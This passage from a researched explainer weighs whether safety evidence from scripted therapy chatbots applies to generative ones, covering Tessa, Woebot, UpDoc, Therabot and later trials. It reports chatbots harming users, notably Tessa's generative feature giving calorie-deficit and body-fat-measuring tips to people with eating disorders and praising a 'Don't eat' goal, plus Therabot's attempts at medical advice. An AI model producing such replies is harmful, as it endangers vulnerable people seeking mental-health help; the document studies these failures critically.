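No humans monitored JEM, and its website told users to contact emergency services for urgent help. Gallagher and Srinivasan write that Woebot Health did not review concerning messages in real time either. But staff in the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, called or texted users who seemed to be in crisis. Human back-up may matter more than how the chatbot produces its replies. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that apps involving licensed professionals were safer, while other AI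 therapy apps were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots.

The exercises don't depend on scripting either. Therapists used thought-challenging and breathing exercises long before chatbots existed, and a generative chatbot can take users through the same steps.

### Does better understanding make up for losing the script?

The strongest argument for applying the evidence to generative chatbots is that the benefit comes from the exercises, and a chatbot that understands its users better should avoid failures like the one the BBC found.

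Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, made much of this argument in a 2024 post for Woebot Health. She wrote that Woebot's success "does not depend on perfect understanding", because the exercises focus on the user's thoughts. She reported that one LLM-based algorithm was about twice as accurate as the company's usual classifier at identifying the problem a user described. Darcy was not arguing that Woebot's safety record applied to any generative chatbot. At the time, people still wrote all the text in the company's public products.

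The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* examines 11 studies and concludes that safety in suicide care depends mainly on "clinical intentionality in design, not the underlying AI technology". This gives some support for applying safety evidence from carefully designed scripted chatbots to carefully designed generative ones. But the review compares clinically designed chatbots with general-purpose and unvalidated commercial ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the technology. That would require comparing scripted and generative versions of the same product.

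Darcy's argument is more convincing for benefit than for safety. The right exercise may account for most of a typical user's improvement, but a single sentence after the exercise could still seriously harm another user.

The strongest argument against transfer is that scripted chatbots caused little obvious harm because they had a closed set of replies. Wysa took roughly this position in 2023, arguing that nobody could validate a generative reply to a suicidal user in the same way, "no matter how appropriate it was". Fitzsimmons-Craft told Michigan Public that her team had used only prewritten replies because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. Wysa was selling a mostly scripted product at the time, so it had a commercial reason to favor scripting, but its reasoning is still sound because evidence about 2,000 sentences is of very little use in judging any others. However, a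 closed set of replies didn't make the chatbots safe for people they misunderstood.

The two sides could agree on a hybrid in which an LLM interprets messages but doesn't write replies, which would probably reduce sorting mistakes. Gallagher and Srinivasan favored this use and said that letting a model write replies needed more safety work. The two sides disagree about whether better understanding is worth the risk of unreviewed replies.

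Whether a generative chatbot is safer than a scripted one depends partly on how often it writes something harmful. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 users disclose that they are in danger. The scripted chatbot misses 50 of them. The generative one misses only 5 but writes a harmful sentence to 1 in 500 of all users, or 20 people, so it fails at most 25 people, half as many as the scripted one. If it writes such a sentence to 1 in 100 users instead, it fails at least 100 people. The comparison also depends on whether a missed disclosure is worse than a harmful sentence. No trial of a purely scripted chatbot could have measured how often a generative model writes something harmful, because no participant talked to one.

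## What happened when scripted chatbots were given generative parts?

Tessa and Woebot began as scripted chatbots, and both later had versions in which a language model wrote some of the replies. These cases come closest to testing directly whether safety evidence from scripted chatbots applies to generative ones, and their results were very different. Tessa's operator added generative answers to a service already open to the public, and the chatbot gave dieting tips to a woman who had mentioned her eating disorder. Woebot Health added several guardrails to a language model and compared it with a scripted version in a two-week trial, which recorded no serious adverse events.

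### Tessa as a scripted program

Tessa started as a way to offer Student Bodies with less staff time. Researchers at several US universities already had this online program, which uses CBT to prevent eating disorders. It worked better with a human moderator, but MDedge, a medical news site, reports that moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, which made the program hard to offer widely. The researchers rewrote the program as an introduction and eight short conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. X2AI, which made Tess, delivered them through Tessa in a fixed order.

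The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), enrolled 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers randomly assigned 352 to use the chatbot Tessa and 348 to a waitlist, and followed both groups for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more with Tessa (*d* = 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six). Overall symptoms of eating disorders also fell more at three months (*d* = 0.29), but not at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or the belief that thinness is ideal.

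The most important result was that, at six months, the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waitlist group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). For example, if 80% of the waitlist group had remained free of an eating disorder, about 89% of the Tessa group would have.

The trial's abstract gives no count of adverse events, but the researchers measured both groups for the harm that people would most fear from a chatbot about food and weight. On that point, the scripted Tessa had better safety evidence than most scripted chatbots. The trial's main weakness was that it compared Tessa with a waitlist. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved, told MDedge that this left open how Tessa compared with other treatments.

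### How well did Tessa's prewritten replies fit?

A good average result doesn't show that each reply suited the person who got it. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) examined the replies in transcripts from an early version of Tessa. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent that version 52,129 comments. Nicholas Jacobson, a co-author, later worked on Therabot.

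Much of the trouble came from praise. The writers wanted Tessa to be encouraging, so it often sent a compliment whatever the user had typed. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognize a moment of confidence. Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, typed "Don't eat", and Tessa invited them to pat themselves on the back. Clinicians could have approved each reply on its own, but in these conversations the replies encouraged what the program was meant to prevent.

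The team replaced much of the praise with neutral lines. It also used X2AI's software, which sorted comments as positive, negative or unsure, to choose between replies. In the revised version, the person who typed "Don't eat" would have been thanked for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this reply no longer praised the plan but still didn't address it.

The crisis module activated nine times during the study, and at least one of these was a false alarm. A user wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning conversations in which people criticize their bodies. The keyword triggered a question about suicide, then a loop of irrelevant messages, and she left and never came back.

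Even so, the script took little work to repair. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months, and after March 10, 2020, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of comments. Chan and colleagues still recommended regular review after a program is finished, because any change can introduce new errors.

For judging whether safety evidence transfers to generative chatbots, Tessa was a scripted chatbot until 2022, because people had written all its replies and the sorting algorithm only helped choose among them. But Chan and colleagues describe this version as a hybrid because of the algorithm, and *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the algorithm means Tessa was never truly rule-based.

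### The upgrade and the dieting advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had helped fund the research, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year X2AI, by then called Cass, upgraded its systems. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI.

The first known complaint dates from October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorders association in Massachusetts, asked Tessa about food and got advice to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws says this text was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it. Both could be right, since Tessa also used some modules from the company's wider platform. Rauws also described a complaint from early 2023 about an answer from the generative feature. NEDA's chief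 executive, Liz Thompson, said she didn't know which incident he meant.

In late May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline drew many people to Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder", and Tessa said yes. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023) reports that it also suggested where to buy calipers for measuring body fat. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specializes in eating disorders, tried Tessa and got the same weekly target. NEDA took the chatbot down on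 May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots.

A doctor might reasonably give much of this advice to a patient who needed to lose weight for health reasons, but it was dangerous for the people who were asking. The danger depended on the user, so a filter for offensive or obviously harmful text would probably have let the advice through.

### Who knew that Tessa had changed?

At first, even the people closest to Tessa did not describe it as generative. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reported that it gave prewritten answers and lacked AI like ChatGPT's. Rauws told the newspaper that some of Cass's chatbots had generative AI, but he didn't say whether Tessa did. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) also reported that Tessa was not built with generative AI, and Fitzsimmons-Craft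 told the magazine she didn't know how the weight-loss advice had got in. Thompson called Tessa "a closed system" in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023).

About a week later, Rauws confirmed the 2022 upgrade in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). He said Cass had acted within its contract with NEDA, which was getting the service for free. Thompson said NEDA had not been consulted about the upgrade or approved it, and had believed the original closed system was still running. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can allow upgrades in general terms without the customer noticing a particular one.

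Before the upgrade became public, Thompson had defended Tessa to The Register by citing the 2021 trial, which she said had "proved the system to be helpful and safe". The trial had tested the scripted chatbot, but she was defending a partly generative one, apparently without knowing that there were two versions. Nothing that users or customers could easily see, such as the name or the program, had changed.

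### Was the generative feature to blame?

The generative feature was probably the main cause of the weight-loss advice. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that AI-generated answers came with disclaimers, and gave that advice as an example. The scripted version would likely have frustrated Maxwell without giving diet advice. When users of that version asked something outside the script, Tessa typically replied that it had no good answer yet and returned to the program.

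The chatbot's users and oversight had also changed. The trial tested Tessa in women who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one, while Maxwell and other visitors to the website had long histories of illness. NEDA intended the chatbot for people at risk, but anyone could use it. Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in developing it, so the people who had repaired the original script were not overseeing the new answers.

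Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that Cass could fix a reported flaw in less than an hour. But restricting the sources doesn't help much when accurate advice that suits one person can harm another, and a quick fix doesn't protect anyone who has already read the reply.

Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people and Tessa exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. If users sent half of the 25,000, about 0.2% of Tessa's replies were unhealthy. Many visitors were deliberately asking about weight loss, so ordinary users may have received unhealthy replies less often. NEDA said that 5,200 people had used Tessa earlier without complaints, but Ostroff had complained in October 2022, and many users who got a bad reply would not have reported it.

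The product still included the eight scripted conversations, and the trial may have been reasonable evidence about them, but it was not evidence about the question feature, which let users bypass the script.

### Woebot with and without a language model

Campellone and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison, enrolling 160 adults in October 2023. They randomly assigned 81 people to a version of Woebot in which a language model wrote some of the text, and 79 to a scripted version with the same features. Both versions asked users how they felt and why, then offered either a thought-challenging exercise or a gratitude journal. Any difference between the groups should therefore come mainly from the model.

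The trial blinded participants to which version they had, and the blinding seems to have worked. In the generative group, 66% guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If everyone who guessed wrong chose the other version, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative one.

A message from someone in the generative group had to pass several guardrails:

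1. Software looked for signs of intended or recent harm to oneself or others. If it found any, it offered helplines and never sent the message to the model.
2. A second classifier looked for off-topic messages, including gibberish and attempts to override the model's instructions, and steered the user back to the exercise.
3. The model received the message along with standing rules, which included not diagnosing, not giving medical advice and not answering off-topic questions.
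4. A filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, screened both the message and the reply for hateful, sexually violent and self-harm content.
5. Woebot's software checked that the reply had the right format and contained no banned words, then showed it to the user.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and found no violations. The main results of the trial were as follows.

| Measure | Generative Woebot | Scripted Woebot |
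|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (maximum 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Average bond with Woebot at the end (maximum 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem summarized accurately | 286 of 292 times (98%) | 178 of 258 times (69%) |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Average number of conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| People with at least one message flagged as concerning | 20 of 81 | 13 of 78 |
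| Serious or device-related adverse events | 0 | 0 |

The scripted version misunderstood nearly a third of the problems users described, while the generative version misunderstood only 2%. This difference supports the argument that language models could prevent many of the failures caused by sorting messages wrongly.

The measure was a lenient test of the model, though. Woebot summarized the user's problem and asked whether it had understood, and the researchers counted how often users agreed. In the paper's example, a user reports a stressful day and feeling depressed. Woebot replies that the stress seems to have left them feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much". People easily accept a loose paraphrase of their own words, so their agreement doesn't show that the model would recognize a danger they only hinted at.

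The researchers also didn't report whether depression or anxiety improved, so the trial can show that people liked the two versions about equally, but not that they benefited equally. It had no follow-up after two weeks and included too few people to test differences between the groups statistically.

### What can 2,207 acceptable replies show?

After the trial, two members of the study team read all 2,207 pieces of text that the model had written. They looked for failures such as advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, and found none. Tessa's dieting tips would probably have failed this check, and Woebot's software might have rejected Maxwell's question as off-topic before the model received it. Cass had added its feature to answer users' questions, while Woebot Health had tried to keep its model from answering most of them.

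The four rules didn't cover everything that could go wrong. One user told Woebot only that they were "hungover". The model inferred that alcohol was the cause and added that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That could be harmful to someone trying to stop drinking. The reviewers recorded the reply as undesirable but passed it because it broke none of the rules. They did the same with three replies in Spanish to a user who had typed in Spanish. Later in the paper, Campellone and colleagues call the Spanish replies a "guardrail break", which doesn't fit well with their reported success rate of 100%.

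They also conclude that no safety-related "hallucination" occurred. The review supports a narrower claim, that no reply broke the four rules.

If none of the 2,207 replies failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.14% per reply (3 ÷ 2,207, by the rule of three). If the hungover reply counts as a failure, the limit rises to about 0.21%.

If 0.1% of the generative Woebot's replies had broken the rules, the chance of seeing none in 2,207 replies would be 0.999<sup>2207</sup>, or about 11%. If 0.2% had, the chance would be about 1%. Tessa's failure rate over the holiday weekend was in the same range. A trial of this size would probably have found a problem nearly as common as the one that shut Tessa down, but it could have missed it.

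The calculation per reply also assumes that failures are independent, and they probably aren't. All three Spanish replies came from one user in one session. If some users are much more likely than others to get a bad reply, it's safer to count users than replies. With no failures among 81 users, up to 3.7% of users (3 ÷ 81) could still be affected, or about 55,000 of the 1.5 million people who had used Woebot. The same 3.7% limit applies to serious and device-related adverse events.

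Most of what the generative group read was probably still prewritten. The model wrote about 27 pieces of text per person, while the average person had 267 exchanges with Woebot. If each exchange contained one message from Woebot, the model wrote about a tenth of those messages. The trial is best seen as a test of a scripted chatbot with small generated parts.

The trial also provides no evidence about how the model would reply to someone in crisis. Although the trial excluded people at high risk of suicide, the software flagged messages from 20 people in the generative group, and none of those messages reached the model. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it means that the lack of serious harm isn't evidence that a product is safe if its model does reply to such messages.

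All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health during the trial, and the company's own team judged the replies. The transcripts are confidential, so outside researchers can't easily check those judgments. The main model, text-davinci-003, came out in 2022 and is out of date. Current models would probably understand users better, but the 2,207 replies don't show what those models would write.

The guardrails may outlast the model, since a company could put similar ones around a newer model. Campellone and colleagues suggest a future study that removes the guardrails one at a time to measure how much each contributes. Until someone does that, a company that copies only some of them can't know whether it has left out the important ones.

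### How much should the model be allowed to write?

The term "hybrid" covers products as different as Tessa and Woebot. Safety evidence from scripted chatbots applies less as the generative model writes more of each reply.

The most restricted design uses the model only to choose a prewritten reply. Clinicians can still read every sentence, so the old review of the wording remains valid. Much of the evidence of benefit should also apply if users do the same exercises. The developer mainly has to show that the model sorts messages at least as well as the old software did. It can test this by running stored conversations through both systems and asking clinicians to judge the replies that differ. Disclosures of abuse or suicidal thoughts need a separate test because they are too rare to affect the average much.

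This design would have helped with some of Tessa's early mistakes, since a good model would classify "Don't eat" as an unhealthy goal. But the script would also need a suitable reply for the model to choose. Some developers prefer to keep the whole conversation rule-based. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes one example, the eating disorder chatbot JEM, which was in public use in both countries after Tessa closed.

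A model can also reword a prewritten reply to suit the conversation. The order and content of the exercises stay the same, so some evidence of benefit still applies, but nobody has reviewed the exact words. Each new sentence can be compared with its approved original, but even a faithful rewording can go wrong if the original doesn't suit the user. Tessa's general praise for "hard work" would have been worse if a model had adapted it to congratulate the user on deciding not to eat. In Thompson's view, "every single word matters" to people with eating disorders, which makes even rewording risky for them.

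Script-constrained generation gives the model more freedom. Experts write the steps of a conversation, and the model receives the relevant part of the script with instructions to cover the same points in the same order. Software or reviewers can then check whether each step appeared, which is easier than judging an unrestricted conversation. But a reply can complete the required step and still contain something harmful. For example, the model that wrote about hangovers and good times was following the program, which required empathy at that point.

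The generative Woebot let a language model write within a fixed protocol. For a product like this, the existing evidence about screening and any crisis messages that remain prewritten still applies, and the trials of the scripted version give some reason to expect a benefit. The developer needs new evidence that the generated replies are safe, including in ways that a short list of rules doesn't cover. The developer also needs a trial that measures symptoms, because a model can complete the steps of an exercise without helping the user think differently.

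Very little of the safety evidence from scripted chatbots applies to a model that writes its own replies. The scripted trials still suggest that people can benefit from CBT exercises in a typed conversation, but they are not evidence that a particular model will deliver those exercises well or avoid harmful replies.

Many products combine scripted and generative designs, and their developers can't use safety evidence from the most restricted part to show that the rest is safe. The chatbot Tessa had eight scripted conversations and a question feature that generated its answers. The question feature mattered more for safety because any user could reach it by asking a question.

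### UpDoc and the fixed protocol

One company reports FDA clearance for a product that combines a language model with fixed rules, though not for mental health. The product, UpDoc, is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025 (K253281). According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company described it in a June 2026 announcement as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs.

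The app keeps conversation separate from treatment decisions. A doctor sets the patient's starting and maximum insulin doses, blood sugar target and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient can report blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by voice or chat, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. If the patient reports a symptom the rules don't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Tessa's question feature, by contrast, composed an answer to a request its designers had never planned for.

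UpDoc's predicate, the existing device it was compared with, was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator in which patients enter data by keypad. The FDA accepted the comparison without any clinical testing of UpDoc. The company can later make certain changes without a new application, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires those changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same data must always produce the same dose.

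Neither FDA document mentions a language model, so that part of the description comes from the company. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the June announcement might refer to a newer clearance. The company's claim also seems to conflict with the health department's statement to MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized no generative device. The department may not count a device whose language model only handles conversation, or the version cleared in December may not have had a language model.

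If the company's description is right, the clearance suggests that the FDA will accept a language model built around a fixed protocol. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm note, attributes UpDoc's success to keeping the model out of the decisions. The remaining danger, Innolitics points out, is that the model might pass on wrong facts. If a patient reports a blood sugar reading of 80 and the model records 180, even a reliable calculator could recommend too much insulin.

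Talking therapy is harder to divide this way because the conversation is a large part of the treatment, whereas software can calculate an insulin dose separately from the conversation. The closest equivalent would be a model that collects the user's answers while fixed rules choose a prewritten exercise. Locking the app whenever a user says something unexpected would not work either, because the chatbot would rarely finish a session. Unexpected comments were the most common source of trouble in Tessa's early conversations.

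## What have trials of fully generative therapy chatbots found?

Dartmouth's trial of Therabot, the first trial of a therapy chatbot that writes all its own replies, is still the most informative. People given Therabot improved considerably more than people on a waitlist, but staff read every reply and stepped in 28 times. Later trials with tougher comparisons have mostly found smaller benefits or none.

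### The Therabot trial

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. Of the participants, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder, and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder; many were in more than one of these groups. People qualified on the basis of their symptoms, although Dartmouth describes them all as diagnosed.

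The team had been developing Therabot since 2019. According to The Mental Elf, this took more than 100,000 hours of human work. The team trained the model on expert-curated dialogues and based the treatment on "third-wave" CBT, a newer family of methods that includes mindfulness and acceptance.

For four weeks, the app prompted people every day to talk to Therabot. For the next four weeks, they could keep using it without prompts. The table shows how much more the Therabot group improved than the waitlist group, with 95% confidence intervals for the effect sizes.

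| Outcome | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9, 27-point scale) | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Generalized anxiety | *d* = 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | *d* = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concerns about weight | *d* = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | *d* = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The effects on anxiety and weight concerns are around the usual threshold for a "large" effect, although the intervals are wide. The benefit for depression is more than twice the roughly 1.5 points estimated earlier for scripted chatbots. Some of that gap probably comes from the trial's design, since all participants had clinical-level symptoms and the control group received no treatment.

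Dartmouth's announcement gives a more impressive figure, a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression. That figure is a before-and-after comparison, and people on the waitlist also improved. By week eight, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 points on the waitlist, just over half as much. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compares the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but the trial didn't assign anyone to a therapist, so his comparison relies on other studies with other patients.

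People sent Therabot 260 messages on average over 24 days and spent about six hours with it in total. The number of messages ranged from one to 1,557. Use rose at times when few therapists are available, such as the middle of the night. Only seven of the 210 participants left the study. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

The Mental Elf points to several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already getting other treatment. Around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy trial are probably more open to AI than most patients.

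### What did the staff do?

Trained staff read each of Therabot's replies after the participant received it. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a company blog post, reports that the safety concerns were about suicidal thoughts and that the corrections followed attempts to give medical advice. The post argues for therapist-led services, so the company has an interest in stressing these problems.

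If Therabot replied once to each message, it sent about 27,600 replies, and staff corrected roughly one in 2,100 (0.05%). That is lower than the 0.1–0.2% of replies that Tessa's operator counted as unhealthy over the chatbot's last weekend, although the two teams counted different things. But if each correction involved a different participant, 12% of users received a reply that staff corrected.

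Staff did not screen replies in advance, so supervision affected only what happened after the chatbot replied. The correction rate is therefore useful evidence about the model itself, assuming staff noticed every unsuitable reply.

If Therabot had told a trial participant to stop taking a medication, staff would have contacted that person and corrected the advice, perhaps before they acted on it. Without staff, a user might have stopped the medication. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team of people, and a company that sells only the chatbot can't assume its users would be as safe.

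Supervision may also have increased the benefit. A call from a concerned professional is a form of care, and some people may take a conversation more seriously if they know someone will read it, though others may hold back. Everyone in the Therabot group had the same supervision, so the researchers couldn't measure its effect.

The 15 safety interventions don't show whether Therabot made crises more or less common, because there is no equivalent count for people on the waitlist, who had no conversations for staff to read.

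This level of supervision would be very hard to maintain in a public service. At the same rates, a service with 1.5 million users, as many as Woebot had, would need about 212,000 safety interventions and 184,000 corrections over a similar period. To find the cases that needed them, staff would have to read about 390 million replies.

Having staff read only the conversations that software flags takes less work, but they will miss problems the software doesn't recognize. For example, an alert for suicidal language would not catch bad medical advice given to someone who seemed calm.

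Michael Heinz, one of Therabot's developers and the trial's first author, said after the trial that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Jacobson told Dartmouth that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions had followed best practice. That gave the team enough confidence to start the trial, but many replies still fell short. The team was still testing Therabot in August 2026, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

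### Later randomized trials

The table compares Therabot with chatbots and apps in later reports. Two are borderline cases because the maternal health chatbot was generative but not designed as therapy, and the abstract of the Mexican trial describes its app only as "AI-powered". A dash means the summaries cited below give no details.

| Product and model | Comparison | People | Length | Supervision | Adverse events |
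|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot: LLM trained further on expert dialogues | Waitlist | 210 | 4 weeks, plus 4 without prompts | Staff read every reply after the user got it | 15 safety interventions; no equivalent count for the waitlist |
| Limbic Care: LLMs with automated checks and some vetted content | Workbook with the same CBT exercises | 540 | 6 weeks | Automated checks; staff read weekly reports of adverse events | Reported by 37% with the app and 38% with the workbook; none serious |
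| ChatMind: LLM with instructions for brief therapy | ChatGPT, or no treatment | 147 | 3 weeks | Automated crisis detection | "No" events reported; no method described |
| Kai: conversational AI | In-person group therapy, or waitlist | 995 | 12 weeks, plus 3 months of follow-up | — | — |
| Maternal health chatbot: generative AI | Monthly children's books | 400 | 12 months | — | No significant difference in emergency visits |
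| App in Mexico: "AI-powered" | No access to the app | 1,964 | 6 months | — | "No evidence of harm" |

### Does a chatbot work better than a workbook?

The trial of Limbic Care is the best test of what a generative chatbot adds to ordinary CBT exercises. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same lessons and exercises for worry, low mood or poor sleep. One group worked through them in conversation with the chatbot, while the other read them in a digital workbook and filled in blank boxes.

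Limbic Care isn't entirely generative. It retrieves vetted material when a user asks for specific therapeutic information, and it directs people in crisis to support services. But a language model conducts the open conversations and personalizes the exercises, so users see much more generated text than users of the hybrid Woebot did.

People spent an average of 61 minutes with the app over six weeks, compared with 16 minutes with the workbook, but the app group's symptoms did not improve more. Depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, though the workbook group's larger drop may reflect its higher starting score.

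Both versions may have worked equally well, or neither may have done much. McFadyen and colleagues think both helped, partly because people who used their materials more improved faster. However, people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep doing exercises. The researchers also argue that both groups improved more than people on waitlists usually do. There is some reason to doubt this, because depression scores on the Therabot trial's waitlist fell by 2.63 points in only four weeks. But people on that waitlist probably started with worse symptoms, so they had more room to improve.

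The Limbic trial has better safety data than most chatbot trials. Every week, researchers asked people in both groups whether they had experienced any new adverse physical or mental health event. App users reported 190 events, and one report included a complaint about the app. That person said it hadn't relieved their work stress. Users could also rate their conversations. They rated 1,222 and marked one as harmful. A therapist reviewed that conversation and judged the chatbot's behavior benign.

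Participants had no clinician guiding them, so this trial was closer than the Therabot trial to how people would use a chatbot at home. No serious events were recorded among the 322 app users, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, even if the researchers learned of every event. They may not have, since about 15% of participants missed the survey in a typical week. The rate of adverse events of any kind could plausibly be from about 10 percentage points lower with the app to 7 points higher.

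The trial also excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. Its 322 app users spent only about 325 hours with Limbic Care in total, roughly half the time that 106 people spent with Therabot.

Limbic ran the trial of its own product, and the team changed some of its plans. It had planned to test whether the app was no worse than the workbook, but instead tested whether it was better. It also replaced completion of therapy with time spent as a main outcome, because it couldn't track which workbook pages people had finished. Neither change makes the app look better at relieving symptoms, but the second affects how to read the engagement result, since time in an app isn't the same as completed therapy.

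### Does a chatbot need to be built for therapy?

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT. ChatMind's instructions follow solution-focused brief therapy, which helps people identify a goal and a small next step. People in the ChatGPT group talked to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot.

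Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with no treatment. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points on depression, but the confidence interval ran from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's, so a worthwhile advantage for either one could easily have gone undetected.

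Many people also dropped out. Kuta and colleagues report in one place that 52% of participants dropped out, but their figures for the follow-up survey imply that 37% were missing. They state that no adverse events were reported but describe no method of asking about them. In the ChatGPT group, they relied on the product's own safeguards.

The result is still a problem for makers of specialized chatbots, because if a general-purpose assistant can produce a similar short-term improvement, the benefit may come from having a responsive conversation rather than from a particular therapy. But the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT is as safe as a specialized product. It excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment, and 60 people using ChatGPT for three weeks is too small a test to rule out rare failures.

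### Comparisons with human help

The trial of Kai in university students had the most favorable result against human help. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that anxiety, life satisfaction and well-being improved modestly more with Kai than with face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist, and that the differences remained three months later. For depression, Kai outperformed the waitlist but not group therapy, and it did not help with symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

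*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar results for 977 students, apparently from the same trial. The findings are encouraging because few chatbot trials compare the product with treatment by a person or follow people for three months. But about 35% of each group was missing at follow-up, and students rated their own symptoms. Group therapy is also a different comparison from individual therapy, since members share the therapist's attention. Kai's investigators see it mainly as an addition to other care or an early form of help.

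It is also unclear how much this trial shows about generative chatbots, because Psychiatric News doesn't say whether a language model writes all of Kai's replies. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation. It tested a chatbot against nurses in Hong Kong in a two-week trial with 124 participants, but a later review classifies that chatbot as a hybrid.

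### Longer trials

The two longest trials had different results. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a US trial in 400 pregnant women and new parents from minority groups. After a year, average depression and anxiety scores were almost the same in the group given the chatbot and the group given children's books. The confidence interval for depression excludes an average benefit of more than about one PHQ-9 point. People who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety, but anxious people may have asked it more questions. The chatbot was a source of information about maternal health, so the result doesn't show that a therapy chatbot would fail in the same group.

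*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial of an app in Mexico with 1,964 women who had mild to severe distress. Access to the app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations over six months. It also made women more likely to seek traditional care, which is some evidence against the worry that apps will replace it. The app is described only as AI-powered, so it could be generative or scripted. If it is generative, this trial is important evidence of benefit outside wealthy countries.

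### How far has the evidence moved since 2024?

Hua and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), which cites the review, LLM chatbots accounted for 45% of new studies by 2024, but only 16% of the LLM studies had tested clinical efficacy. Another 77% were in early validation, where researchers might check the quality of sample replies without measuring whether patients get better.

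There are now many more randomized trials. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025) found 14 suitable for meta-analysis by March 2025. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that another meta-analysis had 20 by November 2026. The two meta-analyses may have used different inclusion rules, so these counts don't give an exact growth rate. Nobody seems to have repeated the earlier review's calculation, so the current equivalent of its 16% is unknown.

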